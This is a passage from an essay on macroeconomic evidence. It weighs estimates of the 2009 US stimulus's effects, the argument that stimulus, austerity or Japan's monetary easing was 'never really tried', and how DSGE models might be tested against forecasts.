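Lindsey accepted that the projection had started too low and tried to correct for it. He kept the shape of the projected path but started it at 8.2%, the actual average for the first quarter of 2009, instead of the assumed 7.5%. He then drew a third line starting at 9.3%, the second-quarter average. Actual unemployment was above all three lines, and he concluded that the stimulus had brought essentially no relief. Econlib (2010) printed his argument beside Romer's.

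The most generous of these lines, which moves the whole path up by 1.8 points, puts unemployment just under 9.3% in the summer of 2010, quite close to the actual rate of about 9.5%. More importantly, Lindsey's method changes the baseline's starting level but leaves the projected turning point where Romer and Bernstein had put it. The economy was losing nearly 700,000 jobs a month in early 2009, so unemployment was going to keep rising from wherever it stood. The New Republic's *Can You Measure The Stimulus?* made a similar objection, noting that by March 2009 the OECD already expected unemployment of 10.3% in 2010.

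Lindsey still had a point, because Romer and Bernstein had projected a fairly prompt decline in unemployment that did not come. Either the stimulus was weaker than they thought or the slump was more persistent, and national unemployment figures can't show which. Arnold Kling, the economist who set the two arguments side by side, had favoured some kind of stimulus and was disappointed by this one. He thought anyone who claimed to be certain either way was "off base".

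### Comparing states

Economists don't need a national baseline if they compare American states over the same period. All fifty had the same central bank and federal taxes. If the government had distributed the money at random, the states that received less would show roughly how the others would have fared with less.

Some of the stimulus money went to states with high unemployment, so simply comparing states that received more with states that received less would make the stimulus look useless or harmful. But Congress wrote the law in a few weeks and sent much of the money through existing formulas. *Geographic Cross-Sectional Fiscal Spending Multipliers* (Chodorow-Reich, 2019) used three sets of these formulas, each taken from earlier research.

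- About $90 billion went to states through Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. States that had spent more on it before the recession got more.
- About $27 billion went on highways, according to such things as the miles of federal road in each state and the traffic on them.
- Several other programmes also used formulas set before the recession.

Chodorow-Reich first used these formulas alone to predict how much Recovery Act money each state would receive by December 2010. He then tested whether states with more predicted money had higher employment over the 24 months from December 2008, allowing for how employment and output had changed in each state during 2008. The result is measured in job-years, each equal to one job lasting one year.

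| Formulas used | Job-years per $100,000 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | 2.29 | 0.71 |
| Highways | 2.22 | 1.22 |
| Other programmes | 1.82 | 0.69 |
| All three together | 2.01 | 0.59 |

The combined estimate implies that a state that received $500 million more than an otherwise similar one had about 10,000 more job-years, or 5,000 more people in work throughout the two years. Each job-year cost just under $50,000, with a 90% range from $25,500 to $73,900.

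The method still assumes that, without the stimulus, states favoured by the formulas would have fared like the rest. States with large Medicaid programmes differ from others in many ways. But the Medicaid and highway formulas favoured different states (the correlation between them is 0.04), and the two gave nearly the same estimate. Hidden differences between states could explain this agreement only if they distorted both estimates by about the same amount.

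The direct estimate for output is much weaker. Chodorow-Reich found a multiplier of 1.53, with a standard error of 1.19, so the 90% range runs from about −0.4 to 3.5. By itself this is compatible with no effect at all. The better evidence is the employment figure, which can be converted roughly into output:

output multiplier ≈ output per worker ÷ cost per job-year ≈ $105,000 ÷ $49,750 ≈ 2.1

Other researchers' results for the Recovery Act range from 0.76 to 3.93 job-years per $100,000, with an average of 2.1, after Chodorow-Reich adjusted them to make them comparable. Daniel Wilson's estimate of the cost per job, for example, falls from $125,000 to $57,000 when it is based on the money spent by March 2011. Wilson had compared jobs in February 2010 with all the money announced by then, much of it unspent. Chodorow-Reich was on the staff of Romer's Council of Economic Advisers in 2009 and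 2010, so he had a stake in the answer, but his choices are easy to check and mostly easy to defend.

### From one state to the whole country

A multiplier across states is not the national multiplier. Valerie Ramey, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, gave an example in 2011 in which the two are completely different. Suppose people spend 60 cents of each extra dollar, always locally, and the government taxes other states to give Mississippi $1. Output in Mississippi rises by:

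0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $1.50

Output in the other states falls by the same amount. The comparison between states finds a large effect, and the national effect is zero.

Chodorow-Reich replies that the tax produces this result. Washington borrowed to pay for the Recovery Act, and if the $1 is borrowed, nobody's spending falls and the national effect is also $1.50. A state still gains because other states will help repay the debt, but in his example this gain is small. A household that treats a one-off gift as wealth spends only the yearly interest on it. With a 3% interest rate, spending that fades quickly and a third of purchases coming from other states, the gift adds about 0.07 to the multiplier.

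Leakage works in the other direction, because spending that goes to other states lowers the local multiplier but not the national one. If people spend 60 cents of each extra dollar and half of that goes to other states, the local multiplier is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.3) ≈ 1.4, but for a country that imports nothing it is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5. Arindrajit Dube, Ethan Kaplan and Ben Zipperer found signs of such leakage between counties. Spending $100,000 created 0.76 job-years in the county that received it, and 3.28 when they counted every county within 120 miles.

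From these arguments Chodorow-Reich concludes that his preferred cross-state multiplier of 1.8 implies a national one of at least 1.7, provided the central bank does not react. A comparison between states cancels out anything that affects them all alike, including interest rates, as House and colleagues showed with their model of the euro countries. The Fed's rate was almost zero from December 2008, so it was not going to raise rates to offset the stimulus. But it could still buy bonds or promise to keep rates low for longer. If it would have done more of this without the Recovery Act, the Act's true contribution was smaller, by an amount that cannot be measured from state data.

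### The case that the money was saved

Taylor looked for the stimulus's effects in household consumption and government purchases, where a Keynesian model predicts they should appear. Federal purchases under the Act never exceeded 0.21% of GDP. Even with a multiplier of 2, they would have raised output by only about 0.4%, so a large effect would have to come from how households and states used the money they received.

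In his account, households saved the money. Income jumped when the government sent out payments in the spring of 2008 and again in the spring of 2009, but consumption barely moved. His regression on data from 2000 to 2011 found that people spent about 85 cents of an ordinary extra dollar and 13 cents of a stimulus dollar. The second estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range that extends to about 43 cents. Romer had conceded in August 2009 that families might at first be using the tax cut to pay off debt.

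States used their stimulus grants to borrow less, according to Cogan and Taylor in *What the Government Purchases Multiplier Actually Multiplied in the 2009 Stimulus Package*. Grants rose steadily through 2009 and most of 2010, while state and local purchases hardly changed and borrowing fell.

The baseline problem applies here too. State tax revenue was collapsing and most states have to balance their budgets, so purchases could also have stayed flat because the grants prevented deep cuts. Cogan and Taylor tried to allow for this with equations that relate purchases to the previous quarter's purchases, other revenue and the grants. They fitted the equations to 169 quarters, but states received the grants in only nine of them, all highly unusual.

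Stephen Marglin and Peter Spiegler reanalyzed the evidence in *Where Did All the Money Go?* and found that states spent about two thirds of the money, and that the stimulus added about 2% to GDP between mid-2009 and mid-2011. Chodorow-Reich compared states and estimated that each extra dollar of grants raised state and local spending by $1.22, though with a 90% range from about $0.20 to $2.30. His earlier study of the Medicaid money found that it mainly prevented layoffs in services that states pay for, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that states saved it. Taylor may well be right about households, but the evidence is against him on states.

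### The multiplier and the forecast

Ramey (2019), in *Ten Years after the Financial Crisis*, reviewed the research and found that most estimates of the average spending multiplier lie between 0.6 and 1, well below Chodorow-Reich's 1.7. Part of the gap comes from how the multiplier is defined. If each dollar of federal money led states to spend $1.22, the direct output estimate falls from 1.53 per federal dollar to about 1.25 per dollar of total spending. Another part arises because Ramey's range is an average over periods when central banks could usually respond, and she allows that multipliers can fall outside it. The uncertainty ranges around the estimates are also wide enough to overlap.

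Later estimates are fairly consistent with Romer and Bernstein's multiplier of about 1.5, which is above Ramey's range for ordinary times but within the range of the state comparisons. A true multiplier of 0.8 is also hard to rule out, and would mean the Act was about half as effective as they projected, but still helpful. There is strong evidence that the money created jobs where it was spent, which counts against the view that such spending has no effect.

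The comparisons between states do much less to settle which Keynesian model is right. The multipliers of 1.5 and 0.5 both came from models in which spending raises output because prices adjust slowly. The models differed over how people form expectations and how much public spending displaces private spending. The comparisons also don't vindicate the forecast, since a model can have the right multiplier and still fail to predict how deep a recession will be. That failure mattered in practice because a government that expects 9% unemployment will ask for less money than one that expects 11%. This is why some defenders of the stimulus later argued that it had been too small.

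Romer said in 2010 that if she were doing it again she would emphasise the estimated effect of the Act instead of the two lines on the chart. She also regretted that the chart showed no uncertainty, although the text had mentioned private forecasts of 11% unemployment without action. The second regret is the better one, because an estimated effect without a baseline cannot be checked against the unemployment figures. Drawing the baseline as a band from 8% to 11% would have shown Congress in January 2009 how uncertain the forecasts were.

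## The defence that a policy or model has not been sufficiently tried

The complaint that the American stimulus was too small has close relatives in the disputes over European austerity and over DSGE models. Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. A theory predicts that a policy of a certain size will bring about a certain result.
2. The result did not come.
3. The policy was smaller or weaker than the theory required.
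4. So nobody has tested the theory.

This defence is sometimes plainly right. If a patient takes two days of a ten-day course of antibiotics and stays ill, nobody blames the antibiotic. But the fourth step is often too strong. Most theories of government spending predict effects in proportion to the amount spent, so if $100 billion raises output by $150 billion, $50 billion should raise it by $75 billion. A half-sized stimulus is still a test, though its results are harder to read because a small effect is hard to separate from everything else that moves an economy. The exception is a theory in which spending has no effect below some threshold, and its supporters ought to say where that threshold is.

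### Duhem, Quine and two missing planets

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a scientist can never test a hypothesis by itself. Getting a prediction out of a theory takes other claims as well, for example that the instruments work and that nothing outside is interfering. These are auxiliary assumptions. If *T* is the theory, *A* the auxiliary assumptions and *O* the expected result:

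if *T* and *A* are both true, *O* follows

*O* did not follow

so *T* is false, or *A* is false, or both are

Logic alone can't narrow it down further. The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point in 1951, arguing that people can keep any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs. In macroeconomics the list under *A* is long and includes the baseline, what the central bank does, how people form expectations and whether anyone spends the money.

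Astronomers have sometimes kept a theory and blamed another assumption for its wrong predictions, with mixed results. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path Newton's laws predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws, blamed the assumption that there were no other large planets nearby, and calculated where an unseen one had to be. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of the spot. Le Verrier later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, which astronomers named Vulcan. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit by replacing Newton's theory of gravity.

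Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that a scientific theory must rule something out, accepted changes like the one that led to the discovery of Neptune, because they could be checked. He objected to changes that rescue a theory by making it harder to refute. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, thought a single rescue was too little to judge by, so he looked at how a theory's supporters behaved over time. He wrote that they refuse to give up a hard core of claims and instead adjust a protective belt of assumptions when predictions fail. He called a research programme progressive while these adjustments lead to predictions of new facts, some of which turn out to be true, and degenerating once they only explain facts that are already known.

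Probability gives a rough idea of how much a policy's failure should count against the theory behind it. Suppose an economist thinks a theory has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right and the policy is big enough, the predicted result is certain. Otherwise, the result has a 20% chance of occurring anyway. If the result doesn't occur, either the theory is wrong or the policy was too small.

| Chance, before the result, that the policy was big enough | Chance, after the failure, that the theory is right |
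|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 30% | 41% |

The top figure is (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8). An economist who doubted from the start that the size was sufficient can keep most of her confidence in the theory, while one who thought it ample should lose nearly all of his. Economists cannot justifiably hold the view in the top row before the result and the view in the bottom row afterwards. Looking up what they wrote at the time can show whether they switched.

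### Buchanan's two questions

Neil Buchanan, an American economist and law professor, had been saying that stimulus never had a fair test while ridiculing people who said the same of austerity. In May 2012, in *Fair Tests of Predictions*, he argued that the two claims were only superficially alike. He asked whether governments had really applied each policy and whether the effects its supporters predicted had followed. He concluded that America had tried a little stimulus and improved a little, whereas Europe had tried a lot of austerity and fallen into a slump.

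He also thought the theory behind stimulus was better, because government purchases add to demand directly, while austerity has to work through confidence. That is a fair reason to find the theory more plausible at the outset, but it isn't evidence of what happened after 2009.

Buchanan wrote that people like Paul Krugman had called the stimulus too small in advance, and the dates bear him out. On 6 January 2009, six weeks before Obama signed the Act, Krugman (2009), in *Stimulus arithmetic (wonkish but important)*, worked through the plan as newspapers then described it. It had about $150 billion a year in tax cuts, for which he assumed a multiplier of 1, and $240 billion a year in spending, for which he assumed 1.5. He reckoned that cutting unemployment by one point takes $300 billion of extra output:

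extra output = 150 × 1 + 240 × 1.5 = $510 billion a year

fall in unemployment = 510 ÷ 300 = 1.7 points

If unemployment would otherwise have averaged 9% over two years, the plan would bring it down to 7.3%. Krugman feared that unemployment would peak at around 9% and come down slowly, and that Republicans would then say, "See, government spending doesn't work."

Krugman repeatedly argued that the stimulus was too small. In a January column that Equitable Growth reprints, he thought the plan unlikely to close more than half of the gap between what the economy would produce and what it could. In Krugman (2009), *What the centrists have wrought*, a post of 7 February, he used the CBO's estimates to put the gap at around $2 trillion over two years, and complained that too much of the money was going on tax cuts. By his January multipliers, closing a gap that size would have taken about $1.5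 trillion, nearly twice what Congress passed. Frankel (2009), *Is $800 Billion Too Big or Too Small?*, answered that it was both. He thought it too small because the CBO estimated that output would fall 7% short of potential in both 2009 and 2010.

So Krugman did make the objection before the result was known, and he put numbers on it. It is harder to say whether the smaller stimulus then had the smaller effect he predicted. Unemployment averaged about 9.5% over 2009 and 2010 and peaked at 10%, so his figures were too optimistic by a point or two. The 9% was only an illustration, but better evidence for a higher figure was already available. Yves Smith (2009), in *Krugman Runs Stimulus Numbers and Finds Obama Plan Wanting*, pointed out that week that unemployment had risen by an average of seven points after earlier financial crises, according to the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth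 Rogoff. The same rise from 5% at the end of 2007 would have taken unemployment to about 12%.

Buchanan therefore goes too far in saying that unemployment responded as it should have, in size as well as direction, because nobody knows what unemployment would have been without the Act. He also says the economy weakened once the money ran out. Growth did slow, from nearly 3% in 2010 to under 2% in 2011, but unemployment kept falling. The comparisons between states are much stronger support. They imply a national multiplier of about 1.7 for the spending they cover, close to Krugman's 1.5, though with a wide margin of error.

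The stimulus also had critics on the other side. In a September 2010 column, reprinted in *Paul Krugman identifies the single biggest, most consequential economic policy mistake* (Weintraub, 2010), Krugman recalled warnings in early 2009 that the plan would send interest rates and inflation soaring. When he wrote, the American government was borrowing for ten years at under 3%, and inflation was about 1%.

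John Taylor found that households had saved their tax cuts from the 2009 stimulus Act and that states had used their grants to borrow less. By July 2011 Krugman largely agreed, writing that it was far from clear that the Act had raised government spending much. He concluded that nobody had really tried stimulus. Taylor answered in *No, A Bigger Stimulus Would Not Have Worked Either* (2011) that his results did not support the view that the stimulus had been too small, and that a bigger package divided up in the same way would have done no better.

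If Taylor's figures are right, he has the better argument, because a stimulus twice the size would also have gone unspent. Krugman would have done better to dispute the figures, since later research found that states did spend most of their grants. Krugman's February 2009 warning about tax cuts holds up better, because he was objecting to the plan's make-up as well as its size.

Looking back on Krugman's warnings, The New Republic doubted that Congress would have passed a much bigger stimulus even if Obama had pushed for one. A theory that is right about what an economy needs may still be of limited use to a president who can't get the recommended policy through the Senate.

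### Whether European governments cut anything

In May 2012 the American economist Russ Roberts wrote that he could not remember seeing evidence that government spending had actually fallen in any European country. *The Austerity Experiment Failed Without Really Starting* (2012) quotes him, then looks for such evidence in official statistics. The same month Veronique de Rugy, an economist who favours smaller government, called for "true austerity" in the *Los Angeles Times*. The blog post that reprints her column, *Austerity?* (2012), sums up the case as slower spending growth plus higher taxes. The Heritage Foundation's *The ‘Austerity’ Blame Game* acknowledged that spending had fallen slightly in Greece and Spain, but not in France or Britain.

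Roberts was right to ask for data, but total spending is the wrong measure. When people lose their jobs, a government pays out more in benefits without any change in policy. If it pays €15,000 a year to each unemployed person and the number of unemployed doubles, its total spending can still rise even if it cuts everything else.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people | 1 million | 2 million |
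| Unemployment benefits | €15 billion | €30 billion |
| Public wages, services and investment | €85 billion | €75 billion |
| Total spending | €100 billion | €105 billion |

Total spending has risen by 5%, to €105 billion, although the government has sacked nurses and cancelled roads. It would have been €115 billion if the government had kept to its original plans, so the austerity amounts to €10 billion.

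Buchanan's *Denying the Failure of Austerity Policies* (Verdict, 2012) added that cuts can themselves raise the benefit bill. He compared this to a family that saves money by skipping its medicines and then has to pay for a hospital stay. His example was Ireland, which cut government consumption and investment every year from 2008, yet spent as much on social benefits in 2011 as in 2009. That money was shared among many more unemployed people, so each received less. Ireland's spending totals are also misleading because they include the cost of rescuing the banks, which was about a fifth of GDP in 2010.

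Even total government spending gives little support to the claim that austerity was not really tried in the places where it was harshest. Greek government spending fell by more than a tenth between 2009 and 2011, before adjusting for inflation, while the number of unemployed people nearly doubled.

Buchanan's measure of austerity also has a weakness. It compares what a government spent with what it would otherwise have spent, which someone has to estimate, and a critic could call almost any budget austere by claiming that the need was greater. House and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the same forecasting formula to every country.

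The sceptics had a better argument when it came to tax rises. Before Europe's cuts began, Alesina and Ardagna had said that growth follows deficit reductions made by cutting spending, not by raising taxes. Someone who believed them in 2010 could fairly object that a programme made up largely of tax rises was not a fair test of their claim. But if that objection were right, the countries that cut spending most should have done better than the rest, and in House and colleagues' comparison they did worse.

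Another version of the defence was that businesses did not trust governments to stick to their cuts. Buchanan (2012), in *Paralysis by Analysis*, addressed the claim that uncertainty about policy was holding austerity back. His sharpest answer, in the companion post, was that if austerity works only when everyone believes it is irreversible, testing it would mean abolishing democracy permanently. This is a form of Popper's complaint, but it is a little unfair, because trust shows up in surveys and interest rates, as the fear of devaluation did in Latvia. Supporters of austerity could have said how much trust they needed and checked whether it existed.

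### When the larger excuse was Krugman's

Krugman did not always hold himself to the standard he met in 2009. In January 2013 US payroll and income taxes rose, and in March automatic spending cuts known as the sequester began. Market monetarists, economists who think a central bank can offset the effect of budget cuts on total spending, expected the Federal Reserve to do so. Krugman wrote that the country was in effect testing their view, and that in practice the Fed could not make up for the cuts.

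Growth picked up during the year. In January 2014 he wrote that American austerity had been small enough for "other stuff" to offset over a single year. Scott Sumner, a leading market monetarist, quoted the two statements together on Econlib and noted that the deficit had fallen by about $500 billion in 2013. That is about 3% of GDP, which is not a small reduction.

The $500 billion fall in the deficit overstates the fiscal tightening. About $130 billion came from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-controlled mortgage companies that had returned to profit, and a growing economy brings in more tax without any change of policy. The choice of dates also favours Sumner's side. Mike Konczal, who had made the remark about a test that Krugman took up, replied that military spending had dropped at the end of 2012, which made growth from that low point look faster. Sumner accepted that measuring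 from the first quarter of 2013 to the first quarter of 2014 weakened his case, but he thought it still held.

Krugman's defence still fails. He had called the budget cuts a test without saying how much they should slow growth, and he called them too small only after he had seen the result. His mistake doesn't show that budget cuts are harmless, since nobody knows how fast the economy would have grown without them.

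Roberts concluded more broadly that the evidence for Keynesian economics was mixed and that most economists judge it by their politics. "Krugman is a Keynesian because he wants bigger government," he wrote, adding that he opposed Keynesian economics because he wanted smaller government. He accused Krugman of remembering "other stuff" only when he needed it, and gave the example of Iceland, whose recovery Krugman had credited to rejecting austerity. The figures support Roberts on Iceland, since its spending cuts and tax rises from 2009 to 2011 were larger than Ireland's.

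The Oxford economist Simon Wren-Lewis replied that statements like this tell us rather a lot about those who make them. In a fuller answer that year, *The Knowledge Transmission Mechanism and Austerity*, Wren-Lewis (2015) accepts that academic economists are open to political influence like everyone else, but holds that most of them outside Germany share a broadly Keynesian view of recessions. He argues that politics instead shaped the advice that reached finance ministers, through advisers, think tanks and central bankers who told them what they wanted to hear.

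Krugman has some support from other economists. In 2012 the University of Chicago's business school asked a panel of prominent economists with quite different politics whether the stimulus had lowered unemployment by the end of 2010. About 80% agreed and very few disagreed. Agreement isn't proof, and Roberts could say that universities lean left. But Roberts's charge, even if true, is about why people believe things, and it gives no reason to think Krugman was wrong in January 2009, when he wrote his numbers down before anyone could know the answer.

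### Japan gets the larger dose

Governments rarely try the stronger version of a policy that critics have asked for, but Japan's central bank did. Japanese prices had been flat or falling since the late 1990s. The Bank of Japan cut its interest rate to zero and, from 2001 to 2006, bought bonds to put more money into the banking system, with little visible effect on prices. Critics abroad, including Krugman and Ben Bernanke, had argued that it was being too timid.

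In April 2013 the Bank of Japan's new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, promised to reach 2% inflation in about two years by doubling the monetary base, which is the cash in circulation plus the deposits that banks hold at the central bank. The Bank forecast inflation of 1.9% for the year to March 2016, excluding the direct effect of planned tax rises. The theory relied heavily on expectations. If people believed the promise, they would expect higher prices, real borrowing costs would fall, and they would spend more now.

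The Bank of Japan carried out its planned monetary expansion in full. It increased the monetary base from ¥138 trillion at the end of 2012 to ¥276 trillion at the end of 2014, speeding up its purchases during that period. Inflation, excluding fresh food and the effect of the consumption tax rise, rose to 1.5% in April 2014 but then fell, and it was zero in the year to March 2016.

In its *Comprehensive Assessment* of September 2016, the Bank blamed the collapse in oil prices, weak demand after sales tax rose from 5% to 8% in April 2014, and trouble in emerging economies. It also found that Japanese people base their expectations of inflation largely on past inflation, so those expectations fell when actual inflation did.

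Of these explanations, oil is the best, since few people in 2013 foresaw that the price would halve. But inflation excluding energy and fresh food peaked only a little above 1%, so oil can't be the full explanation. The tax rise is a poor excuse, because parliament had passed it in August 2012, eight months before the promise, and Kuroda urged the government to go ahead with it.

The finding about expectations is an admission that a central part of the theory was wrong, so it isn't really an excuse. The Bank kept buying bonds for years, until the monetary base was more than four times its 2012 level, but inflation passed 2% only in 2022, when import prices soared and the yen fell. In its *Review of Monetary Policy from a Broad Perspective*, published in December 2024, the Bank estimated that its easing had raised inflation by roughly half a percentage point or slightly more, and output by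 1% to 2%. It acknowledged that the effect on expectations had been smaller than it had hoped.

The larger bond purchases had some effect, but far less than their supporters had promised. This is strong evidence against the claim that a determined central bank can hit an inflation target on schedule, but it hardly weakens the claim that buying bonds raises prices a bit. By 2014 Krugman had begun to argue that a 2% target might itself be too low to shift expectations. He may be right, but someone could say the same of a 4% target if that failed, so supporters of the argument need to say how high a target would have to fail before they abandoned it.

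### Models that merely lacked banks

Modellers who say that the DSGE models of 2007 failed because they had no financial sector are also blaming an auxiliary assumption. In Lakatos's terms, the hard core is the assumption that households and firms plan ahead, and the omission of banks belongs to the protective belt.

Paul Romer (no relation to Christina Romer) argued in *The Trouble with Macroeconomics* (2016) that the belt can be used to explain anything. He mockingly called productivity shocks "phlogiston", after the substance chemists once believed escaped from burning things, and attributed random changes in wages to a "troll" and in prices to a "gremlin". He objected that modellers infer most of these forces from the same movements in the data that the forces are supposed to explain. When critics complained that the wage and price shocks in the Smets–Wouters model were implausibly large,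 Smets, Wouters and a co-author answered that these shocks shrink if the model allows for shocks to people's taste for work. Romer saw this as replacing one imaginary force with another.

His main example is the early 1980s, when the Fed under Paul Volcker raised its inflation-adjusted interest rate from about zero to about 5%. Two recessions followed, unemployment reached 10.8%, and inflation fell sharply. Yet Smets and Wouters, using data that included those years, concluded that monetary policy shocks explain only a small part of the movements in output and inflation.

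This is less absurd than Romer makes it sound. In the model, only departures from the central bank's usual rule are monetary policy shocks, so an interest rate rise that follows the rule is not a shock, however much damage it does. Smets and Wouters could therefore find a small role for shocks without implying that monetary policy doesn't matter. Romer has a point, though, in that it is harder to defend using one fixed rule to describe the Fed both before and after Volcker, who had set out to break with its habits.

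Paul Romer was also angry about the phrase "all models are false", which he called a universal way of dismissing facts. The American economist David Glasner (2016), in *Paul Romer on Modern Macroeconomics, Or, the “All Models Are False” Dodge*, traced it to the statistician George Box, who had meant nearly the opposite. Box wrote that because every model is wrong, a scientist must look out for what is importantly wrong and not worry about mice when there are tigers about. By that standard, the missing banking system in 2008 was an important error. Glasner adds that it is useful to ask whether a theory does better than a rival, but pointless to ask whether it is true in the abstract. He accuses modern macroeconomists of using the Lucas critique to rule out rival theories before comparing them.

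In *Where modern macroeconomics went wrong* (2018), the economist Joseph Stiglitz places the fault in the hard core. He calls the addition of one missing feature after another a "Ptolemaic attempt", after the ancient astronomer whose system needed circles upon circles to account for the planets' movements. A note on his paper, also titled *Where Modern Macroeconomics Went Wrong* (2018), quotes his list of the parts he thinks too flawed to build on, which includes the theories of consumption, investment and expectations. On consumption, he objects that the models assume a single household that plans for ever and can always borrow, when in a crisis many people and firms can't borrow at any price.

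He also thinks economists judge the models by the wrong standard. Getting deep slumps right matters a great deal, while it hardly matters, he writes, whether growth next year is 3.1% or 3.2%. Modellers often remove slow trends from the data and then check their models against the ordinary ups and downs that remain, which can discard the lasting loss of output after a financial crisis.

Defenders of the models have a fair reply to the charge that they invented fixes after the crisis. Bernanke and his colleagues had worked out how to add lending to the models in the 1990s. Wren-Lewis says the profession already planned to work on such frictions, but ranked them below slow-moving prices and wages until the crisis made them the top priority. He thinks it far-fetched that any such model would have predicted the crash, and blames regulators who could see how much banks were borrowing. Defenders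 also ask what should replace the models. Bruegel's *The DSGE Model Quarrel (Again)* reports that Christiano and his co-authors see no credible complete alternative for analysing policy.

Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt, who defend these models, concede that data on the whole economy can't distinguish between many models that give different answers to policy questions. This is Duhem's problem, and their remedy is to bring in evidence from smaller scales, such as how individual firms and households behave, which could rule out some of the models.

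Lakatos would judge the repairs by whether they predicted anything new. In *Macro always fights the last war* (Noahpinion, 2013), Noah Smith doubted that they would. He wrote that when macroeconomists say a model explains a slump, they usually mean only that such a slump can happen in the model, which is true of many conflicting models. He expected new models with banks that would plausibly explain 2008 but leave economists no better prepared for whatever came next.

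Smith's prediction has held up rather well. The best evidence against him is the New York Fed's repaired model, which correctly predicted the slow recovery after 2011. That was a new fact in Lakatos's sense, though a modest one, since simple formulas did as well. But central banks with repaired models, like nearly everyone else, missed the next big surprise, the inflation of 2021 and 2022.

### Five questions to ask

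The defence is worth taking seriously when its supporters can answer yes to most of these.

1. Did they say beforehand how much was needed? A number is much better than "more", because people can go on asking for more indefinitely.
2. Can someone measure the dose without looking at the result? The size of a central bank's bond purchases passes easily. "Confidence" passes only if a survey or a market price stands in for it.
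3. Did they say what a smaller dose would do? If half the policy should have had half the effect, half the effect should be there.
4. Have they named a result that would count against them? Believers in stimulus could have agreed that they were wrong if the states that got more money had gained no extra jobs. For the DSGE models with financial frictions, a long and severe rise in credit spreads followed by a quick recovery would do.
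5. Do they allow their opponents the same excuse?

The law professor Michael Dorf remarked to Buchanan that believers in communism also say nobody has properly tried it, and that supporters of austerity would never accept this defence from them. Macroeconomists have their own example. In the 1970s Lucas and his colleague Thomas Sargent condemned Keynesian models for wrongly implying that higher inflation would lower unemployment. In 2003 Lucas declared that economists had solved the problem of preventing depressions. Paul Romer finds Lucas's mistake far more serious than the Keynesian one, judging by the output the world lost in 2008 and 2009, in a passage that the blogger himaginary reproduces in *The Trouble With Macroeconomics* (2016).

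## What would validate a macroeconomic model

Defenders of DSGE models argue that the models are meant for comparing policies, and that a bad forecast is only weak evidence against them. If they are right, the failures of 2008 prove less than critics suppose, but economists need another way to tell good models from bad ones.

### When there is little to forecast

Edge and Gürkaynak made a careful version of this case in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?* (Brookings Institution, 2010). For each of the 104 dates between January 1992 and December 2004 on which the Fed's staff finished a forecast, they refitted the Smets–Wouters model and a VAR using only data published by then, and compared the two models' forecasts with the staff's.

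By the usual measure the DSGE model did best. Its typical error was smaller than the others' at almost every horizon, for growth and for inflation. Edge and Gürkaynak then checked how good the best forecasts were by fitting this equation to each set:

actual value = *a* + *b* × forecast + error

With perfect forecasts, *a* would be 0, *b* would be 1 and there would be no error. The table shows how much of the variation in the actual figures each set of forecasts accounted for, even after the equation had corrected any steady bias.

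| | Current quarter | Next quarter | Four quarters later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation: DSGE model | 13% | 0% | 1% |
| Inflation: VAR | 17% | 3% | 0% |
| Inflation: Fed staff | 48% | 8% | 0% |
| Growth: DSGE model | 8% | 9% | 7% |
| Growth: VAR | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Growth: Fed staff | 13% | 1% | 2% |

Beyond the current quarter, the forecasts were nearly useless. Someone who knew the whole period's average growth and inflation in advance, and forecast those averages every time, would have done about as well.

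Edge and Gürkaynak blame the period rather than the models. Suppose that next year's inflation will be:

inflation = 2 + pressure − effect of interest rates + surprise

Suppose a central bank foresees pressure that would raise inflation from 2% to 5%, and raises interest rates by enough to offset it. Inflation is then 2% plus the effect of anything the bank did not foresee. An economist who understands this forecasts 2%, and so does one who wrongly believes that inflation stays around 2% whatever the central bank does, so their forecasts are equally accurate. The forecasts would differ only if the central bank stopped responding, when the first economist would forecast 5% and the second 2%.

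This is a good argument for ignoring forecasts made in calm years. Edge and Gürkaynak go too far when they add that the poor record can count in favour of the DSGE model, since the model implies that good policy removes predictable movements. By their own reasoning a wrong model can imply the same thing, so the record doesn't favour the DSGE model over a wrong one. Their argument also suggests that forecasts should be a better test of a model when inflation swings widely. Christina and David Romer had found that the Fed staff forecast inflation very well up to two years ahead in such a period.

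Economists at the Brookings conference criticized the paper from opposite sides. Ricardo Reis pointed out that the model's errors from 2008 to 2010 were large and persistent, which good policy could not explain unless it had suddenly stopped working. He thought bigger shocks had exposed the model's faults. Christopher Sims thought the forecasts were better than Edge and Gürkaynak allowed. Nobody in 1992 could have known the average of the next fourteen years, and among methods that people could have used at the time, the DSGE model beat the VAR and a forecast of no change by statistically significant margins. Interest rates had also moved a great deal in those years, partly in predictable ways, so a model that misjudged their effect on spending would have forecast booms and slumps that never came.

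Sims's point rules out some wrong models, but not one in which neither interest rates nor inflationary pressure matters, because that model also forecasts calm.

Reis suggested judging models by their estimates of a policy's effects. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Fed cut interest rates much further than the model had forecast. When Reis ran the model without the extra cuts, growth was between −0.2% and −0.3% a quarter for most of 2002 and 2003, instead of close to zero. Policymakers want estimates of this kind. But Reis conceded that poor forecasts strongly suggest the estimates may be unreliable, and he wanted more checks against natural experiments and studies of each mechanism.

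The statisticians McDonald and Shalizi accept that a model can forecast well and still be wrong about causes, but they argue that a model with the right causes should also forecast well. Edge and Gürkaynak's example limits this claim, since nobody forecasts well in calm years. A correct model can even forecast worse than a crude formula if there are too few data to estimate its parameters precisely, a possibility that can be checked by computer.

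### Two tests of the Smets–Wouters model

McDonald and Shalizi began with the easiest test they could devise. They generated centuries of artificial data from the Smets–Wouters model with one set of parameter values. They then fitted the same model to those data, starting with 25 years and adding five at a time until they had 275, and repeated this 100 times. The artificial economy followed the model exactly, its parameters never changed, and each search for the parameter values started from the true ones.

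Forecasts stopped improving after about 100 years of data, when their error was slightly larger than with the true parameter values. Several parameter estimates never settled near their true values. The one linking working hours to wages was about 93% too low on McDonald and Shalizi's measure, and the data contained almost no information about how far wages follow past inflation.

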